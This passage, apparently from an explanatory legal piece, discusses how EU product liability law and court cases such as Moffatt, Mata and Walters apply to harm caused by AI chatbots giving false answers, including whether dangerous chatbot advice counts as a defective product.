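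What people knew still matters in two ways. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Developers would find it hard to argue this about invented facts in general, because they have known about the problem for years. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an obvious reason to doubt the answer.

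The directive would not have helped most of the victims described so far. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover the publishers' damaged reputation, Moffatt's fare or the New York lawyers' fine.

| Case or law | Who has to answer | Does it depend on carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | Google | No, though Google had not checked the text after a complaint |
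| *Walters*, 2025 | Nobody | Yes, and Walters had no evidence of any |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | Air Canada | Yes |
| *Mata*, 2023 | The lawyers and their firm | The judge found bad faith, which is worse than carelessness |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | No, but the user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation |

It is also uncertain whether a false answer can count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the harm came from the information and not from the printed paper. The new directive also excludes information as such.

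If a health chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that this too was only information. The injured user could reply that the software's purpose is to produce answers, so it is defective if it produces dangerous ones. The user's argument seems better, because the software produces the advice itself, while a newspaper only carries what someone else wrote. Courts have not yet decided the question. If they agree with the developer, the user would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that somebody should have known the advice was dangerous.
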